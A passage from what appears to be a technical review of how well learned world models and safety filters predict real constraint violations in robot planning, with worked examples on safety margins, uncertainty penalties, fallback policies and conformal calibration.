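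In *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence*, Amiri, Didari and colleagues (2026) correct each short stretch of motion just before a two-armed robot executes it. A learned policy proposes 16 steps at a time, and an optimizer finds a nearby smooth curve that meets the constraints at every instant, including between steps. The curve only approximately meets constraints that keep the hands out of certain zones, because the optimizer simplifies the relation between joint angles and hand positions.

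In their system, a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5.5, chooses the constraints from camera images at the start of a task. The optimizer can find a curve that satisfies all of these constraints even if the model chose the wrong ones. For example, if the model draws a forbidden zone in the wrong place, the planner can report no violation while the hand enters the area that should have been off limits. Amiri and colleagues also attribute most of the uncorrected policies' failures to observations unlike the training data, which motion constraints cannot detect.

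### Planned paths in recorded traffic

Developers of self-driving cars can likewise test either the planned path or the resulting driving. In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path for the next few seconds, which the car never drives. The evaluator measures how far the path lies from the human driver's, or checks whether it crosses the recorded positions of other vehicles. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up. SafeDiffuser's specification scores are open-loop results in this sense.

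Recorded traffic cannot react to the planned path, so a collision count can be too high or too low. If a car following the path brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. If it pulls out in front of another car and the scoring window ends before they meet, the evaluator counts no collision. A closed-loop simulator that only replays the recorded vehicles has the same weakness.

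The two kinds of test can also rank planners differently. Let $y_t$ be the car's sideways distance from the intended line after $t$ seconds. Planner A adds 0.1 m of error every second and never steers back, so $y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1$. Planner B adds 0.3 m every second but corrects half of any existing error, so $y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+0.3$. An open-loop test that restarts from the recorded position every second measures errors of 0.1 m for A and 0.3 m for B, so A ranks first. In a closed-loop test that starts on the line, A is 2 m off after 20 seconds, enough to leave its lane, while B stays within 0.6 m of the line.

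## How well do the warnings of learned world models match real violations?

A plan that fails the planner's constraint test is a warning of a possible violation. If researchers also record where the robot goes, they can measure how often a violation follows a warning and how often one occurs without a warning.

Younger kept both records on two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks. The first is the level 1 task described earlier. The second has ten hazards and ten vases in a 4 m square, and touching a vase is also a violation. He ran 30 episodes for each combination of planner, model and margin, used the same 30 layouts for every planner, and ended each episode at its first violation.

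### What a warning is worth

The test uses what Younger calls a learned barrier, built on his network for estimating clearance. He trained the network on distances capped at 1 m and weighted examples near a hazard up to five times as heavily as distant ones. A plan passes if its clearance minus the margin shrinks by no more than 5% at each of the ten predicted steps. Plans can therefore also fail without a predicted violation. With a margin of 0.3 m, for example, a plan that would pass 0.25 m from a hazard's edge fails, although no predicted state lies inside the hazard.

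With margins of at least 0.1 m, a violation occurred within ten steps of a passing plan on about one in 2,500 steps, compared with one in 33 for a failing plan. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed a failed plan. These figures pool 720 episodes per planner across six world models. Younger's main planner had 12 violations with no warning in the preceding ten steps, and the sampling planners had between 5 and 13, a difference that chance could explain. Younger attributes the gap between passing and failing plans to the learned barrier rather than the search, because planners that search in different ways show the same gap.

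The 93% to 98% needs a baseline, because a single failed plan among the last ten counts as a warning. If between a fifth and a quarter of the episodes ended in a violation, the two rates imply that very roughly 8% of all steps carried a warning. Warnings scattered at random over 8% of steps would appear in 57% of all ten-step windows, so a share of 57% would show no skill. The barrier does far better than that, and its margin over chance is probably even larger because real warnings tend to cluster, which lowers the share expected by chance.

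About 97% of the failed plans were not followed by a violation within ten steps. Not all of these were false alarms, because the planner replaced each plan after one step.

The warning rates exclude runs with no margin. In those runs on the first task, the planner certified nearly every step, yet most episodes ended in a violation. Its warnings must therefore have been much less useful there.

### Warned, and still inside the hazard

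In Younger's main comparison, which covers two of the six models, 21% of episodes with his planner ended in a violation, compared with 25% for each of the two samplers. The difference is not significant, and it disappears when all six models are included. Why does the robot violate the constraint so often if the barrier gives a warning before nearly every violation?

The planner had no safe plan to execute and executed an unsafe one. When no plan passes, Younger's optimizer returns the last plan it accepted, and the samplers pick the sequence that breaks the barrier least. Neither kind of planner has a separate emergency action, such as braking. Most of the robot's violations therefore came after the model had predicted a violation, and missed violations, which dominate when the predicted rate is close to zero, are a small minority here.

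An emergency action would help only if the warnings came early enough, and the published rates give some evidence that they did. The 720 episodes have at most 720,000 steps, so the rates imply that at most about 290 plans passed the test within the ten steps before a violation. About 120 of these preceded the 12 unwarned violations, which leaves about 170 for the roughly 150 or more warned violations. On average, then, about nine of the last ten plans before a warned violation failed the test.

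Ten steps of warning may not be enough for the robot to stop. Some of the warnings may also have occurred when the robot was already inside the margin around a hazard, where nearly every plan fails. Younger suggests using the warning to trigger a fallback controller but has not tested one.

If his optimizer settles on a plan that still breaks the barrier, there is probably no safe plan nearby, whereas a sampler that finds no safe plan may only have drawn too few sequences. On the second task, the share of steps where the optimizer settled on a plan that broke the barrier rose from zero with no margin to 26% with the widest margin.

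### The same constraints on exact and learned states

A robot can also violate a constraint because its planner relaxed that constraint by design. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) studies TierCEM, a planner that makes this choice explicit. TierCEM applies the constraints in order of priority, discarding the sampled plans that break each one. When a constraint would eliminate every remaining plan, TierCEM keeps the plans that break it least.

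The experiment uses a version of PushT in which a forbidden disc lies across the lane that the robot's tip should stay in. Only a narrow set of routes moves the block to its goal without breaking either constraint. TierCEM puts progress towards the goal first, and the experiment varies whether avoiding the disc or staying in the lane comes second.

They ran this set-up in two versions. In one, the planner used the simulator's exact states and exact distances to the constraints. In the other, it used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained vision network extracts from images. A small classifier then estimated from each predicted latent state whether the tip would break a constraint. The table gives the percentage of executed steps that violated a constraint, averaged over 20 episodes.

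| Planner | Disc, exact | Disc, learned | Lane, exact | Lane, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, disc before lane | 0.5 | 10.4 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| TierCEM, lane before disc | 44.0 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
| Constrained cross-entropy, no priorities | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Equal penalties | 19.5 | 34.8 | 15.3 | 19.9 |

These are all real violation rates, without predicted rates to compare them with. The comparison keeps the geometry and constraints fixed and replaces exact forecasts with learned ones, so it measures how much the real rate changes when the planner relies on a learned model. The rates for the lower-priority constraint are high mostly because TierCEM is designed to give up that constraint to make progress.

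With learned states instead of exact ones, violations of the higher-priority constraint rose from 0.5% to 10.4% of steps when that constraint was the disc, but fell from 10.3% to 3.2% when it was the lane. Each change is about two and a half standard errors, so it would be selective to attribute the first to the model and the second to noise. The number of sampled plans also fell, from 1,200 per round with exact states to 300 with learned ones, and a smaller batch is less likely to contain a safe plan.

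The constrained cross-entropy method, which searches for plans that satisfy all constraints before optimizing for the task, hardly broke either constraint with exact or learned states. It left the block an average of 21 pixels from its goal with exact states and 105 pixels with learned states, so the learned model worsened task performance but not constraint violations.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues separated two kinds of error in a simpler experiment, where a point moved around a disc while staying within a square workspace. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

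| What was wrong in the planner | Reached the goal? | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | None |
| Random noise in the estimated distances | No | None |
| Distance network trained on half the workspace | No | None |
| Wrong speed in the motion model | Yes | In 3 of 5 seeds |

When the speed was wrong, the planner had the exact position of the disc and planned a safe arc around it, but the point sometimes cut through the disc when it followed the plan. The error in the dynamics alone caused these missed violations. The errors in distance made the planner stop short of regions that were in fact safe.

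Part of the reason could be that TierCEM judges a plan by its worst step. If the errors at eight predicted steps are independent, the lowest of them is about 1.4 standard deviations below zero on average, so a plan tends to look more dangerous than it is. A distance network that consistently overestimated clearance would make plans look safer than they are. The experiment therefore doesn't show that errors in the constraint test are generally harmless.

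Another PushT experiment used only learned states, with an obstacle and a workspace boundary that the robot could respect while still doing the task. Without constraints, the planner spent 12.0% of steps in the obstacle and 41.0% outside the boundary. TierCEM reduced these figures to 9.6% and 20.9%, but the block's average distance from its goal rose from 14.8 to 26.7 pixels. Reversing the priorities made almost no difference. Conflict between the constraints can't explain the remaining violations, but the published rates don't separate violations that followed a warning from those in plans that had passed the model's check.

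### Dangers that the camera cannot show

In all these tasks, the observations contain the information needed to check the constraint. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) deliberately removes it. Its experiments are the basis for the earlier distinction between failing to recognize a present danger and failing to forecast a visible one.

For the first kind, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. An infrared camera shows the temperature directly, while a colour camera shows little until some of the wax has melted. Kim and colleagues defined overheating by a threshold of 0.75 on the brightness of the wax in the infrared image. They trained three world models on recordings of the task and used each to build a safety filter, a program that monitors the robot and replaces its action with a learned fallback when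 it predicts a failure. They tested each filter in 20 trials.

| Images used in training | Images available in use | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The filter that used only colour images failed in 85% of trials, often despite giving a warning. On average it intervened well before the threshold, but its fallback then left the pan on the plate. A fallback learned in a faulty model can be as wrong as the plan it replaces. Younger's planner has no emergency action, and adding one learned in this way would carry the same risk.

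A simulated version shows how the model learns such a response. A vehicle must leave a hot area before it burns, but the colour camera shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. In the colour-only model, imagined routes out of the area can end in a visible failure, while staying put never does. The filter therefore learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where it burned even though the filter's own test detected no violation.

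A classifier can have high accuracy while detecting few violations, because most cases are safe. In the simulation, a classifier that used colour images labelled 86% of cases correctly, compared with 98% for infrared. But the colour images removed only about 18% of the uncertainty about whether the vehicle had overheated, compared with 91% for infrared.

The table's last row shows a remedy. During training, the model received only colour images but had to reconstruct the matching infrared images too, so it learned how lifting the pan affects the temperature. The robot then needs no infrared camera during operation. The filter still couldn't measure the temperature, and it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with both cameras. Its 20 successes are trials in which the arm lifted the pan. Kim and colleagues ended a trial when the arm had lifted the pan safely or when the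 model's own classifier reported a failure, so the trials are not a full independent record of overheating.

In the second task, an arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera can show spilled rice but not whether the bottle is full, which a touch sensor in the gripper helps determine. The colour-only model could represent a spill, but it assigned a low spill probability to many movements that caused one.

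Kim and colleagues left this model unchanged and made the filter stricter. They recorded 50 movements that had caused spills and set the threshold so that the filter would let through about 12% of such movements. To achieve this, the filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 24% or more when the model used the touch sensor, and 2% or more when it didn't. They then tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

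| Filter | Full bottle: spills | Empty bottle: harmless tilts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 82% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 40% |

The two filters have the same rate of real violations. An evaluator who tested only full bottles would rate them equal, although one blocks twice as many harmless movements as the other.

### What a low violation rate leaves out

A filter can lower the real violation rate by identifying dangerous actions more accurately or by refusing more actions overall, because a refused action cannot cause a violation. An evaluator cannot tell which happened from the violation rate alone. To count false alarms, the evaluator has to know what the refused actions would have done. In a test with an empty bottle, nothing can spill, so any action refused because of a predicted spill is a false alarm.

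*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares a filter's warnings with recorded actions whose outcomes a simulator had already determined. A ball moves through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The camera images show the block, but the data on the ball's position and speed don't include it. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it rejects them. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that follows.

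The study compares filters built on three kinds of latent state: the planner's own, one trained jointly on prediction and safety labels, and one from a separate encoder trained only on safety. The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2% of hazardous actions, then ran the same planner with each filter for 150 episodes. The goal and stop figures cover the 109 episodes in which the block left a path to the goal, while the contact figures cover all 150.

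| Filter | Safe recorded actions refused | Goals reached | Stopped short | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 0% | 48% |
| Exact state | 26% | 74% | 22% | 3% |
| Planner's latent state | 30% | 39% | 61% | 4% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 32% | 68% | 1% |
| Separate safety latent state | 16% | 72% | 22% | 7% |

The jointly trained filter had the fewest contacts in the table, fewer even than the filter that uses the exact state. But it also stopped the ball short of the goal in two thirds of the episodes where the goal was reachable. The filter with the separate safety encoder had the most contacts of the three latent filters, but it reached more than twice as many goals as the jointly trained one.

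Hazardous actions made up 16.8% of the recordings. Per 1,000 recorded actions, the filter on the planner's latent state would refuse about 165 of the 168 hazardous ones and about 250 of the 832 safe ones, so about 60% of its refusals are false alarms. With the separate safety encoder, about 45% of refusals are false alarms.

To find out how much of this caution comes from the latent state itself, the study divides latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. Suppose that cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazardous ones. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action:

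$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

To accept no hazardous actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains one. It then refuses all the safe actions in those cells too, so $D_0$ is the smallest share of safe actions it can refuse. This overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate one. The trained filters refuse less because they can distinguish cases within a cell and may accept a few hazards. The values depend on how finely the researchers divide the space, but the separate encoder kept its advantage at all three resolutions they tried.

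The planner's latent state has such a high overlap because it leaves out the block. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball and action but the block in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs, raising a false alarm each time, and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, missing a hazard each time. With the separate encoder, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

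The overall rate of missed hazards also hides the filter's failure with the block. The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazardous actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those that were hazardous only because of the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards in the recordings involved walls, which the filter could detect from the ball's position. With the separate encoder, the filter accepted 2.9% of block hazards.

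These results come from one maze and one world model, and the first two designs were each trained only once. The filters' thresholds are also based on recorded random actions rather than actions chosen by a planner.

### A constraint supplied as a picture

The studies above fixed the constraint before training the network that recognizes it. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply the constraint at run time as an image of a situation to avoid. The filter compares the latent state of that image with the predicted state and intervenes if the two are too similar. This is close to a planner-only hazard, because the user can forbid a place that had no special meaning when the model was trained.

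Similarity between raw latent states is a poor measure of danger, so Agrawal and colleagues trained another network to make the similarity reflect physical distance. They tested the method on a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. The car fails if its true position comes within 0.5 m of its position in the constraint image. The simulator's coordinates therefore determine whether the car has failed, independently of the latent states that the filter uses.

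The learned fallback kept the car out of the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs from 250 starting positions with a safe way out. A filter trained for one fixed area did so in 90.8% of runs, and one that received true positions and could adapt to any area did so in 98.8%. Without the additional network, the learned fallback's rate fell to 83.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues also calculated which states are truly unsafe, meaning that no steering can keep the car out of the area, and compared the filter's classifications with the results. They report a false-positive rate of 8.2%. The published precision and recall are consistent with that rate only if about 78% of the tested states were positive, so "positive" almost certainly means safe. On that reading, the filter classified 8.2% of the unsafe states as safe and 3.4% of the safe states as unsafe. Without the additional network, it classified 48%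 of the unsafe states as safe.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the filter on a real table, where an arm swept small objects and the filter was meant to keep them out of an area shown in the constraint image. They recorded 30 sweeps towards such areas, then replayed the commands with the filter on. They labelled failures by the distance between the objects' positions and those in the constraint image, and report that fewer than 2% of states were failures. The training labels also came from the objects' positions, measured in image pixels, so the check can reveal misjudged distances but not whether the user wanted to forbid closeness to the pictured positions.

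## Can safety margins and calibration close the gap?

A planner can allow for wrong forecasts by keeping more clearance than the constraint requires. An engineer can make the extra clearance the same everywhere, increase it where the model has little data, or calculate it from errors measured on plans that a robot has carried out. All three methods have lowered real violation rates in experiments, but engineers still need to measure what the robot does.

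### The same margin everywhere

In the disc example, the clearance error has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1 m. If the planner always passes as close as its margin allows, it needs a margin of $2.33\,\sigma$, or 23 cm, to limit entries into the disc to 1%. If the model also overestimates clearance by 5 cm on average, the margin has to be 28 cm. This calculation requires the size and bias of the real error, which can't be determined from the model's forecasts, so researchers often try several margins and observe the results.

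Younger tried safety margins of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 m on his two navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and PointGoal2. On PointGoal1, violations fell from 57% of episodes with no margin to 7% at 0.5 m. On PointGoal2, they fell from 37% to 13% at 0.1 and 0.2 m, then rose to 43% at 0.5 m, where the average return was negative. With 30 episodes per margin, 43% is indistinguishable from 37%, but the rise from 13% to 43% is about 2.7 standard errors. The sampling planners' violation rates changed with the margin in the same way. Violations were lowest at 0.1 or 0.2 m for five of Younger's six ten-step models (three per task), so the steady fall on PointGoal1 seems to be the exception.

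The most likely explanation for the reversal is that a wide margin leaves the planner with no acceptable plan. The first task has eight hazards in a 3 × 3 m square. The second has ten hazards and ten vases in a 4 × 4 m square, and the robot touches a vase when it comes within 0.3 m of the vase's centre. A margin enlarges the circle that the robot must avoid around each object. If the objects were placed at random, the share of floor outside all the circles would be roughly $e^{-A/R}$, where $A$ is the total area of the circles and $R$ is the area of the square.

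| Margin | Floor left, first task | Floor left, second task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 89% | 77% |
| 0.2 m | 64% | 45% |
| 0.5 m | 25% | 11% |

These figures are rough because they ignore the edges of the square and any rules for spacing the objects, but they show how quickly the permitted floor shrinks. The remaining floor may also be in separate pieces. A robot midway between two hazards whose edges are 0.8 m apart is 0.4 m from each, which is safe. With a margin of 0.5 m, it is too close to both, and moving away from one brings it nearer the other.

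When no plan satisfies the barrier condition, Younger's planners rank plans by their total violation, which barely distinguishes a harmless breach from a dangerous one. With a margin of 0.5 m, the violation is 0.10 for a step that reduces the clearance from 0.45 to 0.35 m, and 0.12 for a step that reduces it from 0.12 to 0.02 m. If a planner has to breach the margin, the ranking therefore only slightly favors doing so far from the hazard.

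The share of steps on which the planner certified its plan fell from 81% to 61% on the second task. Younger reports only that violations rose as the share of steps with no acceptable plan nearby grew. Testing whether the lack of acceptable plans caused the rise would take a run in which the robot brakes whenever no plan passes.

### A penalty where data are scarce

A fixed margin of 0.3 m is larger than necessary where the model is accurate to a centimetre, but too small where the model is wrong by half a metre. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes CAP, a method that adds a larger safety allowance where the model is less certain. CAP applies this allowance to a budget on expected cost rather than to a distance.

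Let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state, and $J_c(\pi)$ its true expected cost. Later costs count for less by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. CAP rests on the bound

$$J_c(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a step, and $u$ is an upper limit on the distance between the model's distribution of next states and the true one. The constant $\beta$ reflects how much cost could still follow. The bound holds because replacing one true step with a modelled one changes the expected future cost by at most $\beta u$, and the sum adds up these changes. The average is over states generated by the model, so a planner can calculate it without visiting them. A policy that stays within budget under the inflated cost in the model also stays within budget in the real environment.

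All this depends on knowing $u$. For a world with a finite set of states $S$ and actions $A$, CAP's developers prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the guarantee holds for

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. Their test world was a grid of 8 × 8 cells. With four actions and $\delta=5\%$, the formula gives about $8.9/\sqrt{n}$. The distance in question cannot exceed 1, so the limit carries no information until a pair of state and action has 80 visits. The experiment collected 15,000 samples in total, an average of 59 per pair.

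The developers acknowledge that this penalty can be so cautious that no policy satisfies it. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and adjust the scale $\kappa$ after each episode:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_t)-C).$$

$C$ is the budget, $\alpha$ sets how fast $\kappa$ changes, and $J_c(\pi_t)$ is now the cost measured in the real environment. The penalty grows when the robot's cost exceeds the budget and shrinks when the cost is below it, though never below zero. In 100 random gridworlds, CAP never produced a policy that exceeded the budget, while the versions with a fixed $\kappa$ did. That result supports adjusting the penalty, but it doesn't test the theorem, whose own penalty would have been far larger.

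On harder tasks, CAP used neural networks and a heuristic measure of uncertainty. One task limited the average speed of a simulated running robot. CAP exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, a method that learns by trial and error without a model, needed 1,000 episodes to reach a similar return, and 108 of them exceeded the limit.

The other task was a car race seen from above, with a skidding budget of zero. CAP's car skidded in 93 of 200 training episodes. Because the measured cost can never fall below zero, the update rule never lowers $\kappa$, and it raises $\kappa$ only after a skid. A method that corrects itself this way needs real violations, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not near a person.

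### Handing over to a cautious policy

Inflating costs does not give the robot a safe alternative when the inflated cost is too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that starts from a cautious policy that is already safe, though slow or inefficient. It lets a new policy act only while the cautious one could still take over within budget. At each step, SOOPER adds the real cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. The estimate includes a penalty for model uncertainty. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

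Suppose the cost budget is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. If the pessimistic estimate of a proposed action's future cost is 5, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy acts instead. Because the method uses actual past costs, earlier errors in predicting them don't affect the total.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, uncertainty estimates that cover the true dynamics, and known limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change. The implementation estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, which need not satisfy these assumptions.

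SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on five simulated tasks in which the starting policy had learned from the wrong dynamics. In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive round three tyres, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and again stayed within budget. But the guarantee limits only expected cost, so a budget above zero still permits some collisions.

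A third approach treats high uncertainty as a hazard in itself. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a filter called UNISafe. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures how much their predictions disagree. It classes a predicted movement as a failure if it leads to a known danger or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The filter then learns a fallback that avoids both kinds of failure, steering the robot back towards situations for which the model has data.

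The researchers tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known dangers only | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
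| UNISafe, all uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but overrode more than a third of all steps. The version in the last row also counts uncertainty from randomness in the motion itself, which more data would not remove. It had slightly fewer failures, but mostly because it finished the task less often.

The filter's detection rate depends heavily on the threshold. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the training data contained no failures, so the filter had to detect unsafe states from disagreement alone. It identified 95% of them with the chosen threshold, but 43% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

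Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong prediction. In Kwon and colleagues' driving experiment, disagreement between networks was barely better than guessing at detecting an obstacle. The UNISafe paper likewise warns that a model can be wrong in familiar situations. It also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state, and claims no guarantee for the complete system.

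### A margin from nine measured errors

Split conformal prediction sets a margin from measured errors without assuming that they follow a normal or any other particular distribution. It is called "split" because the errors must be measured on data not used to train the model.

Suppose a robot carries out nine plans, and for each one an observer subtracts the real clearance from the disc from the predicted clearance. The results, in centimetres, are

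$$3,\ -6,\ 12,\ 0,\ 21,\ -2,\ 8,\ 5,\ -9 .$$

A positive number means that the robot came closer to the disc than predicted. Sorted, the list is

$$-9,\ -6,\ -2,\ 0,\ 3,\ 5,\ 8,\ 12,\ 21 .$$

To cover the next error with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the method takes the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ errors, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

For 80% coverage, $k$ is 8 and the margin is 12 cm, so the planner treats the disc as having a radius of 32 cm instead of 20 cm. For 90% coverage, $k$ is 9 and the margin is 21 cm. For 95%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine errors, so no finite margin is guaranteed to provide that coverage. A finite margin with guaranteed 95% coverage requires at least 19 measured errors, and one with 99% requires at least 99.

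The reasoning resembles the argument for the scenario approach. If the tenth error is exchangeable with the first nine, meaning every order of the ten is equally likely, then the tenth is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than the margin.

Under the guarantee, the next plan has at most a 20% chance of both passing the enlarged test and entering the disc. The share of passing plans that enter the disc can be higher than 20%. If only a quarter of all plans pass, up to 80% of those could enter it without violating the guarantee.

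The 20% is also an average over possible sets of nine errors. About one set in five would give a margin that covers fewer than 70% of future errors. With 1,000 measured errors and a target of 95%, the true coverage will usually lie between 93.6% and 96.4%.

A plan with several steps needs a margin that holds at all of them. One method divides the permitted failure probability among the steps. If a ten-step plan is allowed 5%, each step gets 0.5%, and calibrating a margin at that level takes at least 199 measured errors. Another method calibrates on only the largest error from each plan, which takes 19 plans.

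### When the planner chooses the plan

Of the assumptions behind calibration, exchangeability is the one planning is most likely to violate. The measured errors usually come from recorded plans, but the robot executes a plan chosen by a search, which tends to select plans whose clearance the model overestimates. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and calibration on a very large number of recorded plans gives the correct 95% margin of 16.4 cm. If the planner then compares 30 plans with the same true clearance and independent errors, and picks the one with the largest predicted clearance, that plan's error exceeds the margin with probability $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

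One remedy is to calibrate the margin on plans that the planner itself chooses, but changing the margin changes which plans it chooses and therefore the distribution of errors. An engineer can avoid this problem by fixing the margin, running the planner with it and collecting new errors. If too many of them exceed the margin, the engineer has to widen it and repeat the test on new runs.

In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) address part of the problem in simulated parking. They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who tested the pan of wax. Their planner uses LeWorldModel to predict latent states from an overhead camera. One additional network turns these states into a predicted vehicle path, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. For calibration, they recorded the largest scaled error along the predicted path for each of 1,000 held-out trajectories.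 The 95% quantile of these errors sets the width of a tube around every new predicted path.

A shield then checks the whole tube against the constraints. It tests the first action followed by an emergency stop, then the first two actions followed by a stop, and so on. It keeps the longest sequence that passes, so the planner always has a tested way to stop, as long as it had one at the start. For a lorry with a trailer, the tube also covers uncertainty in the angle between the two, so the trailer's possible positions can spread widely even when the predicted path is nearly straight.

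They ran 96 scenarios in each of three settings. The table shows the share of successful runs.

| Version | Car | Lorry and trailer | Car, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Shield without tubes | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Shield with calibrated tubes | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full method had no violations in 288 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Without the shield, 34.4% of the lorry runs were unsafe. With the shield but no tubes, violations occurred in the first two settings. With a penalty for low predicted clearance instead of the shield, 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of runs in the three settings were unsafe.

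The formal guarantee covers less than these tests did. It applies only when the vehicle executes a plan without replanning, and only at the endpoints of 0.2-second action blocks. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 30 cm between endpoints. In the experiments, it replanned after every block. One lorry run lasted 25.4 seconds and involved about 127 plans, each with its own 5% allowance for error. Over that many plans, the guarantee puts no useful limit on the chance that at least one fails.

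Kim and colleagues write that their 95% guarantee is "not simultaneous over all candidates examined by the planner", and that it applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration data. Those data contain actions recorded from expert drivers and controllers, not plans selected by this planner. In the car setting, the planner examines 1,344 candidates for each decision. Extending the guarantee to all of them by splitting the allowed 5% failure probability equally would require at least 26,879 calibration trajectories, and those would have to resemble the candidates.

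The tube also covers only errors in the vehicle's motion, not obstacles that the second network puts in the wrong place. The guarantee assumes that the constraint check is conservative, but Kim and colleagues do not study its calibration. The absence of violations is therefore good evidence about the system in these parking tasks, but it is an observed result that the theorem does not guarantee.

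### Calibrating the constraint test as well

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, calibrate both the predicted motion and the test for a violation. Their method, SLS², works entirely in latent space. It first measures one-step prediction errors on held-out data and finds a region that contains the error with the required probability. The size and shape of this region vary with the state and action. The method divides the total permitted failure probability equally among the steps of the plan.

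The planner then designs a feedback controller together with the path. If the latent state drifts from the plan, the controller steers it back, which can make the uncertainty grow more slowly than if the robot followed a fixed list of actions. The latent states that the robot could reach form a tube, and the whole tube has to pass the constraint test.

That test is a network that scores latent states, with positive scores meaning safe. Nath and colleagues train it on generated images of many configurations, each labeled by the simulator. They then set aside some images of violations and raise the passing score until only a small, chosen share of them would still pass. This step addresses the error that JEPA-Shield leaves uncalibrated. But it has the same weakness as other calibrated tests, because the planner searches for states that pass, and those may include the few violations that the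 network misjudges.

Nath and colleagues also keep the tube inside the region of latent space where most of the calibration data lie. This stops the planner from exploiting predictions far from any data, but it does not make the errors during planning exchangeable with the calibration errors. Suppose that 2% of the calibration data come from a narrow passage, where half of the errors exceed the limit, and that no errors exceed it elsewhere. Then 1% of all calibration errors exceed the limit. If the best route keeps the robot in the passage for half of its steps, 25% of the errors on that route will exceed the limit, even though the robot never leaves the permitted region. Nath and colleagues state the exchangeability assumption and support it by collecting calibration data from runs with varied starting points and goals.

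SLS² reportedly improved both safety and success over earlier planners, in simulation and on real robots. In one simulated task, an arm had to move a cube without exceeding a height limit, and in another it had to keep a joint within a range of angles.

### Hazards without a label

A height limit, like the imaginary disc, need not be a physical object. SLS² can still calibrate a test for it because the simulator provides data on how high the cube is. The same applies to the disc, because its real clearance can be calculated from the robot's true position. The other methods also depend on real outcomes. CAP adjusts its penalty using measured costs, SOOPER adds up the costs the robot has already incurred, and JEPA-Shield compares the vehicle's predicted paths with its true ones.

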